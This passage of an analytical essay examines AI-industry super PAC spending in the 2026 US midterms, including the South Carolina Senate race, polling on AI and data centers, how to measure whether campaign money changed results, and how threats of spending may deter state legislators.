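Graham had problems unrelated to AI. Raw Story's *Darline Graham fumbles again over $500K donation from politically toxic group* (2026) described a poor debate performance in August, followed by an appearance before voters that gave her runoff opponent more to attack. *Annie Andrews Shows Why South Carolina May Turn Blue* (Easley, 2026) reported that Graham complained about having to campaign and that some Republicans in the state doubted she was qualified. Both outlets are hostile to Republicans, but the party's own actions also suggest it was worried. A Republican super PAC put $5 million into the race, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million*, and Trump stepped up his attacks on Andrews. South Carolina had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since the 1990s, so Republicans would normally need little help to hold the seat.

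The national result matters even more. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. According to White, they also took Republican Senate seats in Ohio, Texas, Iowa, Kansas and Maine. None of the losing Republicans there had nearly as much AI money behind them as Graham did, so a Democrat could evidently win a conservative state that year without facing an opponent known for AI money. Andrews's nickname may still have helped, especially by linking Graham to a project that people in Spartanburg were already fighting, but nobody can separate its effect from that of other factors.

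### Others who ran on the issue

In Michigan, Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and linked it to jobs and the cost of living. He wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). He also attacked his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, over support from Elon Musk, the largest donor of the midterms. El-Sayed won. The conservative coalition Alliance for a Better Future had spent just over $1 million supporting Rogers, even though it also wants AI safeguards.

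Outside groups also campaigned on the subject. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who had received help from Leading the Future in her primary, and she lost. The group targeted both Democrats and Republicans (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, put its $4 million into ads attacking the AI records of House Republicans in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) called the ads a test of voters' anxiety about AI.

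Two Make the Road Action organizers argue in the In These Times article *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* that rejecting the industry's money helped candidates win. They cite Will Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who defeated a sitting Republican while campaigning to hold AI companies accountable, among other examples. They also found that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost. Their group heard from voters directly while knocking on hundreds of thousands of doors, but the argument relies heavily on Republicans who lost in a good year for Democrats. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to a progressive, is a more useful example because the national swing toward Democrats can't explain his defeat. The swing also can't explain Jackie Elward's win over another Democrat in a California legislative race.

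### What polls found about AI and its money

Polls consistently show that most Americans were wary of AI and wanted fewer data centers. Their findings on AI money are harder to interpret. The table combines an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026), an online survey titled *Trump and AI* (2026), a Politico poll in *Republicans and Democrats agree on 1 big election issue* (2026), and the Guardrails poll described in Landymore's *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (2026). It also includes the Wall Street Journal poll that the Make the Road organizers cite. Only the question in quotation marks is in the pollster's exact words.

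| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Americans | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Americans | Whether to build new data centers in the US | About two thirds opposed |
| *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | 1,007 likely voters, online | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
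| Wall Street Journal, November | Voters | Whether data centers were a key issue in their vote for Congress | 56% yes |
| Politico, May | Americans | Whether there is too much money in politics | 72% yes, 5% no |
| Guardrails, October | More than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio | Whether AI super PAC money would make them less likely to support a candidate | About three quarters yes |

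Seventy-three percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats supported putting safety first. The Politico poll also found that majorities in both parties see special-interest spending as a kind of corruption that the government should restrict, which is nearly the opposite of the Supreme Court's view.

It is much less certain that these opinions decided votes. The two surveys asked different things, which may be why the Wall Street Journal figure seems to conflict with the Blue Rose Research survey that ranked AI 29th among 39 issues. People readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster brings it up, but in a ranking they have to weigh it against prices and health care. They may also care more about a nearby data center than about AI in general.

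The Guardrails result has a similar problem. According to Landymore, the question asked about a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, but super PACs can't legally donate to federal candidates. Respondents may have pictured a candidate taking the industry's money, which sounds worse than benefiting from its ads. A quarter also said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centers, which is hard to believe when so few voters switch parties for any reason. The poll's comparison between industries is more useful, because any exaggeration would probably affect all of those answers. AI super PACs did worse than Wall Street, crypto or AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, according to Charles Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance.

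In a more realistic test, Politico asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates with different backers. *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports that respondents were much less likely to pick candidates supported by a group seeking looser AI rules. This suggests that voters care about a group's aims as well as the industry that funds it. But in a real election, voters would have to learn who the backers were, and they would also know the candidates' parties.

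### The data center ballot measures

On November 3, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. These votes are stronger evidence of hostility to data centers than a poll, and they help explain why Andrews put "data center" rather than "super PAC" in her nickname for Graham.

The local measures are weak evidence about election spending, though. A voter deciding on a data center may be thinking about water, electricity bills or noise, and doesn't have to choose between candidates or know who paid for an ad. They could reject a data center and still vote for a Republican whom Leading the Future supported. The places that voted were probably not typical either, because measures usually reach the ballot after a company proposes a project or residents organize against one. A better test would compare how candidates backed by AI money did in places with and without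 such disputes, after allowing for party and the national swing.

### Whether naming the donors weakens an ad

Political scientists have tested part of this strategy in experiments, though not with AI money. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack ad from a group they didn't know and gave some of them information about the group's donors. Those participants supported the attacked candidate more than the others did, and some evidence suggested that how the researchers presented the information mattered.

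*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, found that attack ads from unknown groups worked better than attack ads from candidates. Once participants learned who the group's donors were, the two kinds of ad were about equally effective. The group's ad still had some effect after disclosure, and it didn't backfire on the people who paid for it.

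Dowling and Wichowsky's *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015) helps explain why Andrews attached the donors to Graham's name. In its three experiments, people saw the same negative ad with different sponsors. They penalized candidates less for an attack when a group ran it, most likely because many voters didn't connect the group with the candidate, a connection that a nickname makes for them.

The experiments probably overstate what a candidate can achieve by naming donors. Participants learned about the donors around the time they saw the ad, while a real voter may see an ad twenty times and hear about its donors once or not at all. The studies also tested attack ads, but the AI money in South Carolina supported Graham. On the other hand, AI companies may be less popular than the donors in these studies, which would make naming the companies more effective.

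### Pledges to refuse AI money

QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to stop using ChatGPT, organized a pledge to reject money from Leading the Future. More than 50 organizations joined the effort, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement, according to QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*. Prominent signers include Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York. Tom Perriello, a House candidate in Virginia, and Angela Gonzales-Torres, who ran in Gomez's California district, also signed.

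All five are Democrats. The pledge is open to anyone, but its organizers present Leading the Future as a vehicle for Trump's largest donors, and Markey's statement attacks "MAGA tech oligarchs." A Republican who wanted stricter AI rules would have trouble signing a pledge framed this way. The groups that Rouhandeh classifies as AI skeptics spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

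QuitGPT's description of the super PAC as a project of ChatGPT and Palantir is also misleading. Palantir's co-founder supplied well under one percent of the network's super PAC money, and OpenAI says it has no part in the network.

Candidates who sign the pledge can't fully carry it out, because they don't control a super PAC's ads. They can publicly ask the group to stay out, condemn its ads and refuse personal donations from its backers, but they can't send back an independent expenditure. The pledge may still discourage spending, because a super PAC has less reason to spend on someone who will denounce it. It makes little difference for candidates the group would never have supported, such as Markey.

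### When AI money is on the candidate's side

The pledge covers Leading the Future but not Public First, so a signer can condemn one AI-funded network while benefiting from another. Bores was the clearest case of this conflict. He replied that the fight was over how to regulate AI, not between two companies.

Manny Rutinel, who sponsored an early AI law in Colorado, was in a similar position. He won his House race after Chris Larsen's group helped him in the primary and Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent. White counts the result as a win for the Anthropic-backed side of AI money, although the other AI super PACs would hardly consider it a win for them.

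A candidate who objects to Leading the Future because it wants weak rules can accept help from a network that wants strong ones without contradiction. The Politico matchups suggest that voters may recognize that difference. But a candidate who says that billionaires shouldn't choose members of Congress makes an argument that applies equally to Larsen, who is also a billionaire.

Anthropic's ban on using its gifts in elections is a response to the charge that the company bought a candidate's ads, but it doesn't address the broader complaint, because Anthropic's chief executive and employees also gave their own money. Candidates can also truthfully say that the law prevents them from controlling outside spending. Graham couldn't control the outside spending that supported her either, but Andrews still held her responsible for it.

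### Altman's remark

In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was "clearly not working." The remark appears in the title of ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of Politico's article. A few days earlier, Greg Brockman told employees that he was dropping his second gift to Leading the Future and called the matter "so much of a distraction," according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

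Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated Altman's remark as an admission that the spending had failed. The remark is striking because OpenAI's president helped pay for the largest AI network, and Campaign Legal Center lists Altman himself among the industry's political donors. But he spoke a month before the general election, so he couldn't have been judging its results, and most candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries. He may have meant that the spending was making the industry less popular, which was a problem for OpenAI whether or not the ads won votes. Leading the Future kept spending, and probably spent most of its money for Graham after Altman's interview.

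## Measuring whether the money changed results

Whether Altman was right that the spending wasn't working depends on how the candidates would have done without it. Super PACs usually cite a simpler measure, their win rate, the share of their races in which the preferred candidate won. A group can raise its win rate by entering easier races, so it is poor evidence of what the group's ads achieved.

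### How safe seats raise a win rate

After the 2026 election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted slightly differently and grouped the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

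The table starts with the competitive races and adds the easy ones.

| Races counted | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 competitive races | 10 | 56% |
| The same 18, plus 10 easy races | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| The same 18, plus 37 easy races | 47 of 55 | 85% |
| The same 18, plus all 74 easy races | 84 of 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's record in close races is the same in every row. The 56 percent is uncertain because 18 races is a small sample. By the usual statistical margin, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

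The 18 races also include both primaries and general elections. Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general election races, so it must have won 9 of 14 competitive primaries if White counted them all the same way. White reports a similar result for all crypto super PACs, which spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, including $30.8 million backing winners.

Measuring a group's record by dollars instead of races prevents it from improving that record with small gifts to sure winners. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losers. But a single expensive race can dominate a dollar total. According to White, crypto and AI groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by the morning after the election, and more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race.

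A fairer score would compare a group's wins with the number forecasters already expected. In 2024, Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto company Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates. By White's figures, 27 of them had at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and another five had at least a 75 percent chance. Those odds imply about 28 wins, not counting the other seven candidates.

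Donors can also ensure that they back the winner by giving to both candidates. In North Carolina's 2026 Senate race, AI industry donors gave $99,500 to the Democrat, Roy Cooper, and $37,000 to the Republican, Michael Whatley, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*.

### How the two AI networks did

White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, is the most useful public record of these results. It takes super PAC spending from FEC reports and marks a group's goal as achieved if the candidate it supported won or the candidate it opposed lost. Its ratings of how competitive each general election is come from the Cook Political Report. Citation Needed uses the ratings of October 20 for the Senate and October 23 for the House and doesn't update them. This prevents anyone from relabeling a race after seeing the result, but it also leaves any mistakes in the October ratings uncorrected.

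The table covers the competitive races where White listed money from either network. It also includes New York's 12th District because the networks spent so much there. "Competitive" means that White considered the seat competitive in the November election, since Cook's ratings don't cover primaries.

| Race | Seat in November | Network's spending | Primary | General election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
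| South Carolina Senate | Competitive | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Won | Lost |
| Montana 1 | Competitive | Leading the Future, $590,428 for Aaron Flint | Won | Undecided on November 4 |
| North Carolina 1 | Competitive | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | Won | Lost |
| Alabama 2 | Competitive | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Won | Lost |
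| Nebraska Senate | Competitive | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Won | Won |
| Colorado 8 | Competitive | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | No direct spending | Evans lost |
| New York 12 | Safe | Leading the Future, $8.2 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost | No known spending |
| New York 12 | Safe | Public First, $13.2 million for Alex Bores | Lost | No known spending |

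In the competitive seats, the networks' candidates won all five primaries but only one of the four general elections with a known result. Public First also got the result it wanted in Colorado.

The table is far from complete. Axios reported that Leading the Future had entered nearly 30 races by late June. The group also spent close to $5 million on general election candidates who aren't in the table, mostly in safe seats. White found that crypto and AI groups were undefeated in races that their side was certain to win anyway.

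In her tracker on election night, White scored the combined primary spending of crypto and AI groups in 88 seats. She found that the groups had achieved their goal in 80, missed it in four and had mixed results in four. But 28 percent of the $133.8 million they had spent on those primaries went to the losing side.

The individual races are weaker evidence than the table suggests. In North Carolina, Leading the Future got the nominee it wanted, but Representative Don Davis, a Democrat, kept his seat. Marques lost to Representative Shomari Figures despite a new district map that favored Republicans and more than $200,000 in help from crypto groups.

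Ricketts's victory in Nebraska probably had little to do with Public First. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn, about 50 times what Public First had spent in the primary. Colorado's 8th District is stronger evidence for Public First's influence, because the network spent directly against the incumbent, Evans, who lost. But the $600,000 it spent is modest for a competitive House race, and Evans was a Republican running in a terrible year for his party.

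Leading the Future had so few competitive races in the autumn that its record depends on whether Montana's 1st District counts as one. Sledge counted only South Carolina as competitive, as did Hashim (2026) in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. But White listed Montana 1 among the competitive races that were still too close to call on November 4. The network's autumn record is 0 of 1 without Montana 1, and either 0 of 2 or 1 of 2 with it.

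The side the two industries supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. White later reported that Representative Bill Huizenga, whom Fairshake supported, had lost in Michigan's 4th District, bringing the total to ten losses in thirteen races.

### What the networks said about their results

Stan reported that Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Hashim likewise wrote that safety groups had "won big." The claim of victory is fair about South Carolina, but it's harder to defend when applied to what Public First got for its own money.

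Public First spent $23.3 million on federal races, including $14.2 million supporting Bores and Marques, who both lost. At least 61 percent of that spending therefore supported losing candidates. Leading the Future spent $5.3 million out of $37.3 million, or 14 percent, supporting Graham and Buckhout, who also lost. Counting other losing candidates would raise that share, but the network would need to have spent about $17 million more on them to match Public First's percentage.

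Leading the Future had the better year when measured by dollars. But that measure counts Bores's defeat as a full success for the network, because "goal achieved" does not depend on the winner's views on AI.

Leading the Future's own claims date mostly from the spring, when Moffatt cited its early wins as a reason to expand.

News coverage can also treat a win as proof of influence. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an ad for Chris Gober, "helping him win" a Republican nomination. The ad may well have helped, but the spending and the win don't show that it did, because Gober might have won without it.

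### What an effect would be

The effect of spending is the difference between two election results, only one of which ever happens:

effect = vote share with the spending − vote share without the spending

If a candidate gets 52 percent of the vote with a super PAC's spending and would have gotten 50.5 percent without it, the effect is 1.5 points. The spending changes the winner only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than the spending moved the margin, so a tiny effect can be enough in a close race, while even a large one may not be enough in a lopsided race.

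Researchers can't observe the second number in the formula, so they have to estimate it from other candidates, places or times. Simply comparing candidates who had a super PAC's support with those who didn't overstates the money's effect if the group picked stronger candidates. Suppose the supported candidates average 54 percent of the vote and the others 48 percent. If the supported candidates would have averaged 53 percent without the money, it accounts for only one point of the six-point gap, and the other five come from the group's choice of candidates.

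AI groups chose likely winners. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI-related PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. Leading the Future's late entry into Tom Sell's Texas runoff is an even clearer example.

Selection can also hide an effect. The political scientist Gary Jacobson showed in 1978 that House incumbents who spent more tended to do worse. This happened because incumbents raised and spent the most when they faced a serious challenger. A super PAC that rushes money to a candidate in trouble, as Leading the Future did for Graham in the last week, can look ineffective for the same reason.

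### When opponents answer with money

If one side's ads gain a candidate three points and the other side's ads take them back, the result looks the same as if nobody had advertised, even though each campaign had a three-point effect. This was the basic problem with measuring the effect of the ads in New York's 12th District. A donor deciding whether to attack a candidate also has to consider the money the attack will bring to that candidate's side, as it did for Bores.

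The response to AI money extended well beyond the other AI groups. Tech Oversight Project cites estimates that campaigns spent about $60 million on ads that mentioned AI or holding technology companies accountable. AI super PACs spent $79 million. Campaigns would have spent some of the $60 million on other ads anyway, perhaps about prices or health care, so the total doesn't measure the backlash. But a study of the super PACs' ads would have to account for a large volume of hostile advertising about the same industry.

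The AI super PACs' $79 million was also a very small part of the total, about 2 percent of the outside spending alone. Outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on House and Senate races and candidates raised another $3.33 billion, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. The super PACs' share was larger in the primaries, where total spending was much lower, so an effect would be easier to find there.

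### A swing that moved every race

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. Hashim called the result, by some measures, the best for Democrats since Watergate.

Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, wrote that the country turned out to be just over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. With an error that size, a Republican whom forecasters expected to win by three points would lose by about one. A tracker using October ratings would count a super PAC's support for that candidate as a mistake, even if the ads had worked as planned.

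Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative coalition that wants AI safeguards, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. Spending in those races was about $2 million, according to White's figures. The Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. A national vote against Republicans explains these losses better than a backlash against candidates helped by the AI industry, because the industry opposes regulation and this coalition wants more of it.

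Groups that supported Democrats had records that looked just as impressive, for the same reason. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together won all six races it spent in. If each race had been an independent coin toss, the chance of winning all six would be 1 in 64. But a national swing moves elections held on the same day together, so the six wins may be closer to one piece of good luck than to six separate successes.

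Hiscott and Hendrycks concluded that AI's influence on the congressional results was unclear, even though their newsletter comes from an AI safety organization. Hashim, who also expected the election to bring stronger AI laws, wrote that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

The national swing matters much less in primaries, because all the candidates usually belong to the same party. A good year for Democrats, for example, doesn't favor one candidate over another in a Texas Republican primary. Primaries are therefore a better place to study the effect of AI money, and both networks spent most of their money on them.

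### What research has found about political ads

Political scientists have several ways to estimate what would have happened without the ads. One is to compare neighboring counties on opposite sides of a border between television markets. Campaigns buy ads for a whole market, so these counties can see very different numbers of ads even though their voters are otherwise fairly similar. The county that saw fewer ads is therefore a good guide to how the other would have voted with less advertising.

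Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti applied this method to presidential elections in *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018). They found that when one party's advertising advantage increased by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between places, the gap between the parties moved by about 0.5 points. Total turnout didn't change. They concluded that ads worked mainly by changing which party's supporters voted.

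John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw covered many more offices in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), which studied elections for president, Congress, governor, state attorney general and state treasurer from 2000 to 2018. They compared places on either side of media market borders, and also compared changes over time in places where advertising rose by different amounts. Ads had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Unlike Spenkuch and Toniatti, they found that ads worked mostly by persuading people rather than by getting one side's supporters to vote.

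In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits, so the finding applies less directly to television. Kalla and Broockman did find that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measure elections, where voters can't rely on party labels.

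These findings conflict less than they seem to. A half-point effect on the margin is too small for most field experiments to detect, but it would decide a very close election. The last two studies also give some reason to expect larger effects in a House primary.

*When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) found that in the 2020 presidential election, messages about Joe Biden changed people's views more than messages about Donald Trump, whom voters already knew better. By the same reasoning, messages about a newcomer like Jessica Steinmann in Texas should change more views than messages about a well-known candidate, though the study tested presidential nominees, who are far better known than anyone in an open House primary.

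Another study gives a reason for caution. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 presidential campaign ads from 2016 to 34,000 people, in 59 experiments during the primaries and general election. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small in the primaries, for attack ads, and for ads from outside groups. But most of the candidates were already well known, and participants saw each ad only briefly, whereas a super PAC shows the same ad many times.

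Timing matters too. In 2006 Rick Perry's campaign for Texas governor let four political scientists, Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw, randomize when and how heavily about $2 million of early ads ran in different markets. Perry's support rose sharply where the ads ran, but the gain faded quickly. A super PAC that buys ads months before a primary may be paying for an effect that disappears before anyone votes.

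There is less good evidence on outside money. In *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared states where Citizens United had struck down a ban on corporate election spending with states that never had one. They estimated that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning state House races by about four percentage points. Because they measured the effect of a change in the law, they couldn't separate the effect of ads from other ways corporate money might help a party. Still, the result suggests that outside spending can matter in the small legislative races where Meta put most of its political money.

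None of these studies measured a super PAC's effect in a crowded congressional primary, where most of the AI money went. Much less research exists on such primaries than on general elections, partly because they have fewer polls and a different set of candidates each time.

### A rough calculation for a House primary

The following example applies Spenkuch and Toniatti's result to a hypothetical House primary with 80,000 voters, in which a super PAC spends $2 million. It is not an estimate of what any AI group achieved.

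1. A typical advantage in advertising moves the margin by 0.5 points, which is 400 votes out of 80,000.
2. Assume that $2 million in one district buys twice that advantage, and that the effect doubles with it. The margin then moves by one point, or 800 votes.
3. Assume also that ads are five times as effective in a primary as in a presidential election. The margin moves by five points, or 4,000 votes.

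| Assumption about ads in a primary | Change in the margin | Votes | Cost per vote of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As effective as in a presidential election | 1 point | 800 | $2,500 |
| Five times as effective | 5 points | 4,000 | $500 |

The factor of five is a guess. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's findings support a larger effect in less prominent races, but their study didn't cover House primaries. The second assumption is also uncertain, because television costs vary widely between districts and ads become less effective once voters have seen them many times.

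A five-point change could decide a close primary, but most primaries aren't that close. Kelly Hancock, whom Meta's committee supported for Texas comptroller, lost by almost 34 points. Bores lost by about four, so he would have won with a five-point change in his favor.

Given the same numbers, counting wins can't reveal much about whether the ads worked. Suppose a race is even before the ads begin, and the final margin typically differs from the forecast by 15 points, which isn't unusual in a primary with few polls. Ads that move the margin one point in a candidate's favor raise that candidate's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 53 percent, and ads that move it five points raise the chance to 63 percent.

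A researcher would need about 110 evenly matched races to distinguish a 63 percent success rate from luck with reasonable confidence. Together, AI super PACs spent money in 68 seats, and many of those were never close. Their ads could have had a large effect, by the standards of political advertising, without detectably changing their win rate.

If the five-point figure is right, though, a donor might still find the price attractive. At $2 million per race, a 13-point increase in the chance of winning works out to about $15 million per additional House member. At the lower figure, the cost is about $75 million, roughly what Leading the Future's federal super PACs raised in total. These estimates ignore any goodwill or fear that the spending creates.

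### What data would settle it

The published work on AI money in 2026 is mostly counts of dollars, ads and winners. White, Sledge and Stan show where the money went, but none of them estimates how the same candidates would have done without it.

A good study could start with primaries in districts that cross the border between two television markets. Researchers would compare precincts on either side of that border, using records of how often, when and on which stations each ad ran. They would also need similar records for streaming and social media, where groups can target ads by ZIP code or individual voter. FEC filings don't contain this information, and Leading the Future's use of two little-known Delaware companies makes it even harder to reconstruct.

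Polls taken before the first ad would also help, especially if the same people were polled again later. Campaigns and super PACs often have such polls but publish them only when the results favor them. Tech Oversight Project notes that campaigns also test their messages before paying to air them. Those tests could show which ads persuade people in the short run, but not whether the effect lasts until election day or holds up after an opponent responds.

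A list of the races each network considered but didn't enter would help researchers address selection bias. If a network ranked open seats by how promising they looked and had money for only the top 20, researchers could compare the candidates just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups would have similar prospects, so a large difference in their results would be hard to explain without the money.

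The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that only the super PAC networks can run. A super PAC could send its mail and online ads to a randomly chosen set of neighborhoods, skip the others, and compare the official results by precinct. This would add little expense, though the group would reach fewer voters. Leading the Future has enough money left to do it in several primaries in 2028. It would have less incentive to publish the results, because if they showed no effect, lawmakers would learn that they had little reason to fear its spending.

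## Whether the threat of spending deters state lawmakers

A super PAC can change policy without spending anything on an election if a legislator drops an AI bill for fear of an expensive opposing campaign. Spending reports would not record this effect. Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores may therefore have mattered more in other states, where legislators were deciding whether to write similar laws, than in Manhattan.

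### How a threat can replace a payment

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) studied interest groups that can only harm officials, whereas most theories of political influence assume that groups offer officials something they want. The officials in the model are honest and want to be reelected. They always choose good policies when left alone, but only some of the time when a group can harass them. Di Tella told the economics publication ProMarket that he had known good people in government who took no money and still couldn't deliver good regulation.

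The two economists and a third colleague later put the choice into a simple formula. In *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006), whose title means "silver or lead," a group offers an official a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p*. The official earns a salary *w* and pays a personal cost *c* for giving in, such as a guilty conscience or the risk of getting caught. The official gives in if

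w + b − c ≥ w − p

The 2003 model has no bribes, so *b* is zero and the official gives in when *p ≥ c*, meaning the punishment would hurt at least as much as giving in. For a state legislator, *p* might be a lower chance of reelection and *c* the loss of a bill they believe in.

The group pays for the punishment only when someone refuses. If a share *γ* of officials can be moved, a threat without bribes is worth making on average when

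γ × value of the favor ≥ (1 − γ) × cost of the punishment

By this logic, the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores was the cost of carrying out a threat that had failed to deter him. The spending would succeed as a threat only if it deterred other people.

Dal Bó and colleagues add that popular politicians are less vulnerable. A public attack can also backfire because voters may take it as a sign that the target is honest. This is less likely if they don't know who is behind the attack, but Bores made sure that voters knew who was behind the attacks on him.

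Both models assume that officials believe the threat. *Influence by Intimidation* (2022) proposes that a firm lobbies a regulator partly to show that it could punish the regulator later, and that the regulator judges how credible the threat is by how committed the firm seems. Leading the Future's announcements of how much it had raised could have worked the same way.

### The iceberg theory

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) tries to explain why industries contribute so little compared with what they gain from government. The American sugar industry gained over $1 billion from a federal program in 1998 but contributed only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. The paper argues that the contributions a group actually makes are a small part of the pressure on candidates, who also want to keep an interest group's money from going to their opponents.

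In the model, candidate A accepts a deal with the group if

A's chance of winning with the deal ≥ A's chance of winning if A refuses and the group gives B the maximum

Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give the opponent $10,000 if the stronger candidate refuses to help. The stronger candidate then offers as much support as $12,000 would buy without threats. The weaker candidate offers $8,000 worth of support, the difference between the threatened $10,000 and the $2,000 the rival received. The group spends $2,000 and gets the influence that $20,000 would buy without threats.

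The theory predicts that such groups give mainly to likely winners and rely on threats alone in close races, where money for either candidate could hurt the other. Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern of giving in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats resembles it, but a group that only wanted allies in Congress or a high win rate would choose the same races.

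Limits on contributions weaken the threat. A sugar PAC could give a candidate at most $10,000, but independent expenditures have no limit, so the theory should apply more strongly to super PACs. The sugar PACs had $800,000 in reserve. If the likely winner of every House race had feared that all of it would go to their opponent, the threats would have totaled $348 million. But a fund can threaten everyone with the same money only as long as few of them refuse to comply.

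### Twenty sponsors and five attacks

Suppose twenty legislators sponsor an AI bill, and a fund has $10 million, enough for five attacks at $2 million each. An attack lowers a sponsor's chance of reelection by 20 percentage points. If nobody knows who the targets will be, each sponsor faces

expected loss = chance of attack × damage = 5/20 × 20 points = 5 points

The sponsors care about the bill to different degrees. Ten would give up to 4 percentage points of their chance of reelection for it, five would give up to 8, and five would give up to 25.

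1. The ten least committed sponsors face a loss of 5 points, so they withdraw.
2. The fund can still afford five attacks, but only ten sponsors remain. Their expected loss doubles to 10 points, and the five who would accept only 8 withdraw.
3. The last five are certain to be attacked and lose 20 points each. They would accept 25, so they continue.

A super PAC with only enough money to attack five of a bill's twenty supporters could scare fifteen of them into withdrawing their support. If the last five then give up because they think the bill can't pass, the super PAC doesn't have to spend anything.

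Now suppose a rival fund promises to defend any sponsor who is attacked, and its ads undo half the damage.

| Situation | Chance of attack | Damage if attacked | Expected loss | Sponsors who withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty sponsors | 25% | 20 points | 5 points | Ten |
| Ten sponsors left | 50% | 20 points | 10 points | Five more |
| Five sponsors left | 100% | 20 points | 20 points | None |
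| Twenty sponsors with a rival's protection | 25% | 10 points | 2.5 points | None |
| Forty sponsors, same mix, no protection | 12.5% | 20 points | 2.5 points | None |

The rival keeps the whole group of sponsors together, even though it undoes only half the harm. Adding more sponsors would also keep the group together, so the threat should weaken as more states take up AI bills.

Twenty points is probably too high for most incumbents, since political ads usually have small effects, but the threat can still deter legislators who believe that figure. The assumption that targets are random is also unrealistic. Leading the Future attacked the RAISE Act's best-known sponsor but not his co-sponsor Micah Lasher. Targeting like this should discourage legislators from leading on a bill more than from signing on to someone else's.

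### What the groups said

The industry-backed groups made clear that a legislator's record on AI could have electoral consequences. Newsio reported that when Leading the Future named Bores as its first target, its leaders tied the decision to his bill, calling it a "clear example" of state laws that would slow American progress. Pluribus News reported the same week that industry groups had signaled stronger resistance to AI rules, including on the campaign trail. Future Caucus quoted Brian Baker, who helps run Meta's main committee, as saying the country needed state legislators who would "champion our tech future."

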